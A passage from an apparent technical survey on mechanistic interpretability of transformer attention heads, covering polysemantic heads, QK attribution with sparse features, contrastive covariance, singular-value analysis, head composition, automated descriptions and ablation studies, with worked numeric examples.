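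Heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while one is usually enough for head 5.5. On repeated random tokens, the induction score of 5.1 rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the match grew longer, whereas 5.5 started at 0.7. In ordinary text, replacing a token so that only one still matched reduced the score of 5.1 from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

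Later work has used other measures, so its results are hard to compare with the 90 percent estimate. He et al. cite a 2024 study in which attempts to interpret more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads failed. Failing to interpret a head is different from finding that it does several things, since a head can have several clear roles or no recognisable role. Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity appears to increase with model size, but give no figures.

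*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes an automatic test for image models. The test takes pairs of images that differ in one property, such as colour or shape, and measures how similarly the model represents them, before and after switching off one head. A head counts as polysemantic if removing it significantly changes the similarity for several properties. This is faster than reading features, but a head with one general function that affects both colour and shape would also count as polysemantic.

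### Splitting a head into parts

The most direct proof that a head is polysemantic would be to replace it with several smaller heads. For the line-width head, Luger and colleagues propose, as future work, finding weights for three heads that each carry out one behaviour, then checking that together they reproduce the original head's output.

The parts of a split head have to do different things as well as reproduce its output. You can replace any head with two copies that attend in the same way and each write half as much, and they will add up to the original on every input, however many behaviours it has. In a successful split of the line-width head, the part for years would respond to "776" after "1" and write almost nothing at newlines or inside long words. The rest of the time, it would need a sink for its attention.

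A harder problem is to decide when a head should be split at all. Jermyn and colleagues tried to solve this automatically by training a layer with many heads to imitate one of the original attention layers. They added a penalty that favours simple heads:

penalty for one head = (size of QK circuit × size of OV circuit)^β, with β between ½ and 1

Here, a circuit's size is its nuclear norm, the sum of its strengths in all directions. A circuit that uses four directions with strength 1 each has size 4.

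The penalty differs between a collection of separate rules and a single broad rule. Suppose a head contains four unrelated rules, each of which finds one kind of match and writes one piece of information. Four small heads could replace it. Now suppose a head can find a match in any of four ways and copy any of four kinds of information, in every combination, as an induction head does on a larger scale. Replacing it would take 4 × 4 = 16 of the smallest possible heads. With β = ¾, the penalties are as follows.

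| Behaviour | One head | Separate small heads |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated rules | (4 × 4)^¾ = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Four ways to match, four kinds of information, in any combination | (4 × 4)^¾ = 8 | 16 × 1 = 16 |

The penalty is lower when the unrelated rules are in separate heads and the broad rule is in a single head. This makes the question of whether a head does one thing fairly precise. A head has one behaviour if how it finds a match doesn't affect what it copies, and several if each kind of match goes with its own kind of output. By this standard, the line-width head should split into several heads.

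Some heads in the new layer carried out specific rules and others appeared to do induction, but the results were messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspected the training was at fault. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and they had no clear measure for comparing versions. They thought the approach could probably work, but not easily, and turned to simpler experiments.

One of those experiments suggests the boundary between one behaviour and several may be gradual. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their 100,000 features by the combination of heads each feature used. Features in the same group have similar attention patterns but move different information, so a large group could be a single broad behaviour, such as induction. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural point at which to separate narrow rules from broad behaviours. If these were two distinct types, there should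 have been many small groups and a few large ones.

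## Explaining why a query matches a key

When a query lies next to a key on a joint map, the head would probably give the pair a high score, but the map doesn't show what they have in common. For example, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The match could depend on the words' sound, their spelling, their place at the end of a line or the subject of the poem, and the two points could look equally close in each case. QK attribution and contrastive covariance are both meant to identify the properties behind a score. The first uses features from a sparse dictionary, and the second uses examples that differ in one chosen property.

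### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The dot product of a query and a key can be written in terms of the two tokens' residual streams, x_q and x_k:

q·k = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If both vectors are sums of parts, it can be multiplied out like (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used a sparse autoencoder to provide the parts. At each token, the autoencoder gives

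x = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b + e

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, fᵢ is its direction, b is a constant bias and e is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this for both x_q and x_k gives one term for each pair of active features:

aᵢ a′ⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation at the query's token and a′ⱼ is the activation at the key's token. The remaining terms have a bias or an error on at least one side. All the terms add up exactly to the dot product.

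Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku 3.5 a short text that mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary". The model completed it with "Sue". In the heads responsible, features for "Mary" on the query side matched features for "token after 'Mary'" on the key side. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched each other. The table uses invented numbers for a head with two-component queries and keys. The vectors in brackets show each part after multiplication by the query or key matrix.

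| Query side | After "Mary" (3, 0) | Aunt's name (0, 2) | Bias (0, −1) | Error (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Aunt's name (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Bias (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Error (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The full query is (3, 3) and the full key is (2, 1), so their dot product is 9, which is also the sum of the 16 entries. The feature pairs contribute 10, the terms with a bias but no error contribute −1, and the error terms cancel. In practice they may not cancel, and a large error term means the dictionary is missing something the head uses.

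The two feature matches are independent, since "Mary" contributes nothing when paired with the aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real heads and concluded that the table of feature interactions has a rank of at least two, so no single pair of query and key directions could produce it.

The key-side bias has no effect on attention, apart from the effects of normalisation. It is the same for every token, so its column adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and cancels in the softmax. The query-side bias does affect attention, because it can favour some keys over others whatever the current token is. In the aunt example, it interacted with general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names anyway.

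Unlike the products in BertViz's neuron view, these terms don't depend on the coordinates of the queries and keys. Any change of coordinates that preserves the dot products leaves W_QK, and therefore every entry, unchanged. But the terms do depend on the dictionary, since another dictionary might split "aunt's name" into several features and spread the 4 over several smaller entries.

### Complications in real models

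Many models normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues replace this step with a linear approximation so they can still treat each feature separately. Rotary position encoding also complicates the expansion by making the score depend on the distance between the tokens, which the residual stream may not contain. The expansion still works for a given pair of positions if one includes the rotation in W_QK.

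There are also many terms. With 100 active features at each token, plus a bias and an error, there are 102 × 102 = 10,404. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and label each feature with a description. HeadVis can also show marginal attributions, which add up all the terms that involve one feature. In the table, the marginal attribution of "Mary" is 6 − 2 = 4.

The most important limitation is that the terms explain a score, whereas the attention weight also depends on the competing scores. A token may receive most of the attention because something suppressed the scores of other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to look for such inhibition by hand.

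Several other papers use related methods. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already written the residual stream as a sum of features, errors and a position vector. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) project each feature through a head's query and key weights without running any text. This shows how a feature could affect attention when it is active, but not how often it is active. They found that features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 take part in attention most in the middle layers.

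### From attribution to intervention

A head can have a high score for a pair of tokens without contributing much to the prediction. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between a source feature s at one token and a target feature t at another, one layer later:

head loading = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

Here vₛ and vₜ are the features' directions, and V and O are the head's value and output matrices. The loading is large only if the head attends to the source token and copies something that aligns with the target feature. QK attribution then explains why the heads with large loadings attended to the source token.

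In a simpler prompt, Haiku 3.5 has to repeat "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". Earlier in the model, a group of heads copies information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Their attention scores come mainly from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names. Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because the earlier heads have marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

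To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side of the later heads without changing their value vectors. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

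They also found heads that check whether a statement is plausible. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, it uses "concordance heads", where features for yellow and banana raise the attention score. Features for red and banana raise the score in a separate group, the "discordance heads". Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. They found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right colour or sum and then compared it with the one in the question.

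The eigenvalues of W_QK provide a check on this interpretation without a dictionary. They tended to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Two tokens that share a property get a higher attention score when the direction for that property has a positive eigenvalue, and a lower score when the eigenvalue is negative.

For the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the method picked out query features for opposites and key features for adjectives. Suppressing the features for opposites made the model produce synonyms of "petit". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar case in a model with sparser attention. Key-side features for "large" and "opposite" helped explain one connection, and the heads' value and output weights turned "large" into "small".

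In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues used a feature-by-feature breakdown to control emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Intervening in the query–key part gave close to 40 percent more control than conventional steering, which is further evidence that the terms in the breakdown can describe something the model uses.

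### The rhyming induction head

HeadVis runs QK attribution for any pair of tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features. Luger and colleagues applied QK attribution to the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The tokeniser splits "gleam" in two, and they started from the second piece.

The leading query feature was for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the leading key feature was for a line break after an "ee" sound. In ordinary induction, the query would contain "the current token is X" and the key "the previous token was X". The rhyming head works the same way, but matches sounds instead of tokens. An earlier head presumably copies the sound from "dream" to the line break, just as one copies "Aunt" to "Sally".

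In the OV circuit, the leading feature on the value side was for a line break, and the leading feature on the output side was for predicting one. The head therefore copies what a literal induction head would copy, and differs only in matching more loosely. A display of the attention weights couldn't have shown this.

The feature labels still need checking. "Gleam" and "dream" end with the same spelling and the same sound, so someone labelling a feature from such examples could easily confuse the two. One could test the head on "theme", which rhymes with "dream" but is spelled differently, and on "bread", which contains "ea" but pronounces it differently.

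Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". One head links items in the same position in two lists. In terms of features, all these matches have much the same form as literal induction.

### The answer selection head

The head linked to multiple-choice questions was harder to explain. Anthropic's earlier analysis had found that a query feature active when the model is about to answer such a question matches a key feature for "correct answer", and that the head then copies the answer's label. Kamath and colleagues moved the "correct answer" features from one option's tokens to another's, which changed the model's answer and confirmed that these features matter.

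When Luger and colleagues ran attributions on other passages, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, they found different features but a similar arrangement. The key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. In every case, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token.

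The features in these examples don't overlap. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general rule or several unrelated rules that happen to look alike.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in contexts much broader than multiple choice. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the key weights map them to similar directions. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side.

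Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has three components and the key matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0.2, −0.2, 1).

| Feature | Direction in residual stream | Direction in key space | Cosine with "correct answer" in key space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| Relevant sentiment | (0, 1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | 0.92 |
| Colour | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.20 |

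Before the multiplication, all three features are at right angles to each other. Afterwards, a query that points along (1, 0) matches the first two equally well and doesn't match the third, so the head has in effect put the first two into one category. A plot of the residual stream wouldn't show this category, and a PCA plot of the keys might not either if the keys differed more in other ways.

High similarity alone would be weak evidence, because a key has far fewer components than the residual stream. Among 10 million random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.44. The similarities also depend on the coordinates of the key space. But chance doesn't explain why the closest features have related meanings.

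When the line-width head matched years, the features most strongly connected to a year feature were all about years. This contrast suggests that the answer selection head's rule is unusually general, though Luger and colleagues have examined only a few examples.

### Finding a match by contrast

Lee and colleagues avoid dictionaries altogether. They choose a property, such as category, and collect queries together with keys that match them on it and keys that don't, keeping other properties the same as far as possible. For each pair, they multiply every component of the query by every component of the key. This gives a square matrix, written qkᵀ, with 128 × 128 entries for a head in Llama 3.1 8B. They then average the matrices in each group and subtract:

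ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over non-matching pairs

They call this difference a contrastive covariance, although they don't subtract the mean query and key as one would for an ordinary covariance.

Suppose queries have the form (s, 2) and keys the form (t, −3), where s and t are +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and both categories are equally common. The second components keep the queries far from the keys, as in many current models, but don't depend on category.

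| Average over | q₁k₁ | q₁k₂ | q₂k₁ | q₂k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Non-matching pairs | −1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large negative term cancels, leaving only the interaction that depends on category. The diagonal entries of qkᵀ add up to the dot product, so the diagonal entries of ΔC add up to the average advantage of a matching key. Here the sum is 2, the difference between −5 and −7.

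In a real head, the relevant interaction can involve many components at once. Lee and colleagues find this interaction with a singular value decomposition, which writes ΔC as a sum of paired directions, one for queries and one for keys, each pair with a strength. They take the rank of the property to be the number of pairs needed to account for 99 percent of the total squared strength. If the strengths are 10, 3 and 0.5, the first two pairs account for 99.8 percent, so the rank is two.

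The paired directions can also serve as the axes of a joint map. Projecting queries onto the query directions and keys onto the key directions removes most of the information unrelated to the chosen property. The maps in AttentionViz keep that information.

### A test with known answers

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task. Each input contained 16 items, each with one of ten labels and two hidden codes. A selector contained the same two codes as one of the items, and the head had to attend to that item and report its label. Different random matrices converted the codes into vectors for items and selectors, so the head had to learn which item directions corresponded to which selector directions.

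The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and most reached 99 percent accuracy. The method recovered the length of each code as long as the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. For a code of three signs, each +1 or −1, the projected queries and keys formed the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corners.

Lee and colleagues then swapped part of the target item's key with the same part of another item's key. Swapping the parts for both codes moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention, except when the codes nearly filled the head. A random swap then replaced almost the whole key, so it was no longer an informative control.

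When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in superposition and the method no longer recovered their lengths. Even when the head had enough dimensions, if the codes consisted of continuous numbers, the method returned the whole code as one subspace, although the head represented each number as a separate feature. A subspace found this way corresponds to the property the experimenter chose, which may combine several of the model's own features.

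### Categories, order and words in Llama

For Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts that list items from several categories and then ask for one category. They picked the three heads that attended most selectively to the right items. Separate calculations for five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) each gave a rank of one.

This rank may be weaker evidence about the head than it seems, because all the queries in one calculation are for the same category. If they were identical, ΔC would be that query multiplied by the difference between two average keys, which has rank one whatever the head does. The interventions are better evidence. In 1,000 new prompts, swapping the five category dimensions between two items' keys moved much more attention than swapping five random dimensions. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads probably also use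 properties that the contrast did not capture.

In the prompts about objects in lettered boxes, a head could match the right box by its order, such as being the second box mentioned, or by the word itself, such as "jam". To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object and shuffled its position. To isolate the word, they compared each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object. They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box out of nine at least 30 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance.

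Order usually had a rank of two or three, even though nine unrelated positions could have taken up eight dimensions. Word identity usually had a rank of nine or ten. The ranks levelled off as the number of objects grew, so they don't simply reflect how many objects were in the prompts. An ordinary PCA plot also showed order in its first few components, but it couldn't give the rank or locate word identity.

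The swaps described earlier confirmed that both properties affect attention. Lee and colleagues also measured how much of each score the two properties explain, by dividing a query into three parts:

q = q_order + q_word + q_rest

Because the score is linear in the query, each part of the query contributes to it separately. In the example shown, word identity contributed more than order, perhaps only because it has more dimensions, and part of the score remained unexplained. The breakdown also revealed small errors that the final attention weights could easily hide, with order favouring one wrong box and word identity another. Any overlap between the two subspaces counts towards order, because the calculation removes order first.

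### A dictionary or a contrast

QK attribution can reveal a match that nobody thought to look for, such as the one between rhymes. But it needs a dictionary trained on the same model, and someone has to interpret the features. It also explains only one pair of tokens at a time. For the line-width head, the attributions on individual years looked right but did not show that the behaviour stops after 1986.

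Contrastive covariance needs only a few thousand prompts and the head's queries and keys. It describes a property over many examples and measures how many dimensions the property takes up. But it can find only properties chosen in advance, and the prompts must not differ in other ways. For example, if the matching items in a test of category also tended to come earlier in the list, the result would mix category with order.

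The two methods would work well together. After an attribution suggests that a head matches rhymes, one could write pairs of lines that do and don't rhyme, find the subspace that separates them, and swap that part of the keys. The part of the score that the swap doesn't explain would indicate how much depends on something else.

### Reading the weights directly

A third approach applies the singular value decomposition to W_QK itself, so it needs neither a dictionary nor contrasts:

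q·k = Σ σᵢ (x_q·uᵢ)(x_k·vᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a direction on the query side, vᵢ is its partner on the key side, and σᵢ is the strength of the pair. *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes that a head has at most as many pairs as a query has components, which is 64 in BERT-base. The two directions in a pair can differ, so a head can match one property in the query with another in the key. For example, a query for fruit can match the key for "apple".

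Lee and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2024) used this approach to find channels for position and content in vision transformers. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* combines the approach with the split between position and content described earlier. Most pairs specialised in one kind of interaction, and some linked parts of the same object. The supervised model concentrated its interactions in a few strong pairs, while DINOv2 spread them over many.

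Evidence suggests that these directions can correspond to features in language models too. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few pairs of directions account for a head's attention only when a relevant pair of features is present. In Pythia, the decomposition generally became sparser during training. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) developed methods to identify the low-dimensional features that pass through tokens and cause heads to attend to them.

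But singular directions are always at right angles to one another, even if the model's features aren't. The choice of directions is also arbitrary when several pairs have the same strength. For example, if a head matches the query's first component with the key's first and the query's second with the key's second, equally strongly, turning both axes by 45 degrees gives an equally good description. A head that compares many properties equally has this problem in many dimensions.

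### Why high-rank rules are hard to show

A rank-one rule has one direction for queries and one for keys, so a single axis can display it, and a sentence such as "requests for fruit attend to fruits" may describe it. With more dimensions, a plot has to leave something out. Word identity in Llama has nine or ten dimensions, and Lee and colleagues needed two kinds of plot to show it. UMAP showed the clusters of words more clearly, while PCA better showed that queries lined up with keys.

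Describing a high-rank rule can be easier or harder than drawing it. Literal induction matches thousands of different tokens, but "find an earlier copy" describes every match. The answer selection head has no description that is both short and precise. A list of its feature pairs would be accurate but could be far too long to read, since a dictionary of 10 million features allows 100 trillion pairs. "Find the relevant content" is too vague to predict where the head will attend. Luger and colleagues say they can't test the head systematically without a more precise description.

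One response is to break attention into simpler units. Low-Rank Sparse Attention uses the units with one output direction described earlier. Ideally, He and colleagues would have given each unit only one query direction and one key direction too, but performance dropped as they reduced the number of query and key dimensions, especially below that of the original heads. They therefore kept the full number and let groups of units share query and key weights. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units per layer share 96 sets of these weights, and in Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 share 256.

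Some of the resulting units are easy to understand. In Llama, three units respond to the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) added such units to Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, along with the feature pairs that explain where each one attends.

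But the division can also split up a rule that is simpler as a whole. He et al. list separate units in Pythia for induction on last names, on abbreviations, in Italian and after "and" or "with". Each unit has a clear label, but "find an earlier copy" might describe many of them. Each unit's matching rule also still has up to 64 dimensions, so it remains difficult to explain why a query matches a key.

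Luger and colleagues suggest that most attention behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features. Others may need nearly all of a head's dimensions, and nobody has yet fully worked out such a case.

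## Testing a description of a head

Luger and colleagues had no precise rule to test for the answer selection head, but they found a rule for another middle-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5, the one whose top query and key tokens are mostly place names. The rule predicts the head's attention very well on sentences they wrote themselves, but much less clearly on ordinary text.

### From odd examples to a rule

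One passage counted against the natural first guess that the head links related names, such as a team and its player. There, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets. In another passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which seemed to have nothing to do with places.

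Luger and colleagues then typed in sentences in which one item did not belong with the rest. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list. The head seemed to avoid attending from a name to things that belong with it, a behaviour the researchers call same-set suppression.

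To test this, they generated 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", each with one foreign city. In 98 percent of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. If the head's attention didn't depend on which country the cities were in, the foreign city would get the most attention only about 20 percent of the time.

The head's queries and keys also fit the rule. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, using short phrases such as "The country France", and subtracted the average query and the average key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign. The sizes of the query-key cosines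 depend on the arbitrary coordinates of queries and keys, but their signs don't, because a cosine always has the same sign as the dot product.

The value near zero suggests that the head doesn't need to recognise foreign cities. Suppose a country has a score of −2 with each of its own four cities and 0 with the foreign one. If we ignore the rest of the sentence, the softmax gives the foreign city 65 percent of the attention and each of the others 9 percent.

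### Where the rule falls short

Luger and colleagues went back to the head's dataset examples and found that many did not clearly fit the rule. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They think they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98 percent figure comes from a single sentence template, so it measures how reliable the rule is in that setting, but not how much of the head's ordinary behaviour the rule explains.

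The puzzling link from "Ivory" to "a" unexpectedly fit the rule. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a" again.

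| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Zambia and its capital suppress the attention, as the rule predicts. But the median for the other countries is also far below 0.87, so something else about Ivory Coast must raise the score. The roles also differ, because here the country itself is the odd one out, whereas in the test sentences the country attended to a city that did not fit.

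It was still unclear why a Zambian feature was active at the word "a". The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys respond to. A reader cannot discover this from the tokens and attention weights alone.

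### How heads work together

When a head reads what an earlier head has written to the residual stream, the two heads compose. Elhage and colleagues distinguished three kinds of composition, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses to map the connections in whole models:

- **K-composition:** the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys, and so which tokens attract attention. The Zambian case is an example.
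- **Q-composition:** it affects the later head's queries, and so what a token looks for.
- **V-composition:** it affects the later head's values, which changes what the head copies but not where it attends.

Induction heads commonly depend on K-composition. An earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses this information in its keys.

A composition score measures how well two heads' weights fit together:

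C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's OV circuit, and R is the matrix through which the later head reads. For K-composition, R is the later head's QK circuit. The bars around a matrix mean the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in the direction (1, 0) and the later one reads only in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6. The score is zero if the two directions are at right angles. For randomly oriented heads, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, so a typical chance score in GPT-2 small is about 0.036.

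Wang calculated the score for every pair of heads in seven models and found that 70 to 89 percent of pairs were far from chance, some above and some below. Since so many heads could communicate, a high score is weak evidence that two of them do so on a particular text. A direct test in the Zambian passage would be to remove the earlier head's output at "a" and see whether the attention from "Ivory" falls.

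### Different claims need different tests

A description of a head can include claims about where it attends, what causes the attention and whether the head matters to the model's output, and each kind of claim needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The head attends from one kind of token to another | Predict its attention on new text and compare the result with a simple baseline |
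| A certain property causes the attention | Change that property in the text or in the vectors, keeping the rest the same |
| The head matters to the output | Remove or replace the head's output and measure how the prediction changes |

The 185 sentences test where the same-set head attends, and replacing Ivory Coast tests what causes the attention. Neither test shows whether the head affects the output, because later layers might not use what it writes.

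Changing a word is an easy way to test a cause, but it can also change the vectors of every later token. Swapping only part of a key, as Lee and colleagues did with the lettered boxes, isolates the property better. Trying many replacements, as with the African countries or the sweep through the years 1000 to 1999, also helps because a single replacement may be unusual.

### Predicting attention on new text

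A prediction is only impressive if it beats a simple rule. In their study of translation models, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) called a head syntactic only if it matched a grammatical relation at least 10 percent more often than the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. On held-out sentences, the best head for attending from verbs to their subjects was right 45 percent of the time in a model trained on a standard translation dataset, compared with 35 percent for the fixed-distance rule. In a model trained on film subtitles, the figures were 77 and 45 percent.

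Language models can now write such predictions. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave examples of a head's attention to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it for a Python program that reproduces the pattern from the text alone. They then showed the model the program's best and worst predictions, and it revised the program once. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

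They scored each program by intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of tokens, this compares the real weight with the predicted one, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.54.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues also searched all the programs written for the same model and kept the one that fitted best. The selected programs had an average IoU of 0.69 in GPT-2 small, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, although an appendix gives lower figures, 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. An IoU of 0.69 means that a program places roughly 82 percent of its attention where the head does. BERT's heads were much harder to predict.

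The programs were less successful as descriptions of the heads they were written for. Their average IoU was 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama. For more than 95 percent of heads in both models, a program written for another head fitted better. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from having hundreds of programs to choose from.

Null attention also makes high scores easier to get. If a head puts 90 percent of its attention on the first token, a program that always predicts the first token has an IoU of 0.82 but leaves out everything else the head does. Such programs were the best fit for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. The test passages were simple children's stories, so the programs might do worse on more varied text.

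Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with the programs' attention weights in place of the heads' own. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average. Question-answering performance hardly fell with 30 to 40 percent replaced, but this is weaker evidence for the programs than it seems, because deleting the same heads did about as well until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results favour the programs more clearly, since in GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level tested.

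*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) used GPT-4o to describe what heads copy instead of where they attend. The method, MAPS, converts a head's OV circuit into a table of how strongly each input token promotes each output token. For the 30 input tokens that the head amplifies most, it lists the five outputs each promotes most strongly. MAPS then prompts GPT-4o to find a pattern in these pairs. One head, for example, mapped units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month". GPT-4o reported a pattern in 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Its judgement of whether there was a pattern matched human judgement 80 percent of the time.

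A language model can also score a description by using it to predict when a head will be active. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), GPT-4 did this for ten prompts per head. The score was the average of its accuracy on active and inactive prompts, so always answering "active" would score 0.5. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make correct predictions without using the explanation. Repeating the test with the wrong head's description, or with none, would show how much the right one helps.

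### Removing a head

To find out whether a head affects the model's output, researchers usually ablate it, replacing the head's output with something less informative. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose one component of a head's output averages 5 and is 6 on the current text. Zero ablation changes it by 6, but mean ablation changes it by only 1. A head that writes almost the same vector everywhere could therefore look important under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation.

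Early ablation studies found that models could do without many of their heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect, and four of these improved the translations. Removing heads together is a tougher test, because a model may need one of two similar heads but not both. They could remove about 20 percent of the translation model's heads together, or 40 percent of BERT's, before performance noticeably fell.

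Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share, 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model, and its BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations out of 100, fell by only 0.15 points. But they pruned only the encoder and kept training it during pruning, so the remaining heads could adapt. Heads with clear positional or grammatical roles were the last to be removed. In these models, at least, the heads easiest to describe also tended to be the most useful.

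In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) extend this to larger language models by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They train the gates twice on a task, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them. If a gate stays open both times, the head helps with the task, and if it stays closed both times, the head interferes. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant to the task.

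In four Llama 3 models, about 63 percent of heads were irrelevant to a set of grammar tasks, 65 percent to commonsense questions and 39 percent to mathematics. But the heads that mattered varied between runs. Only about 1 percent helped with grammar in all ten runs, while about 70 percent helped in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, so calling a head unimportant after one ablation can be misleading.

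Null attention offers a simple way to predict which heads can be removed. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads with the highest average attention to the first token. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.
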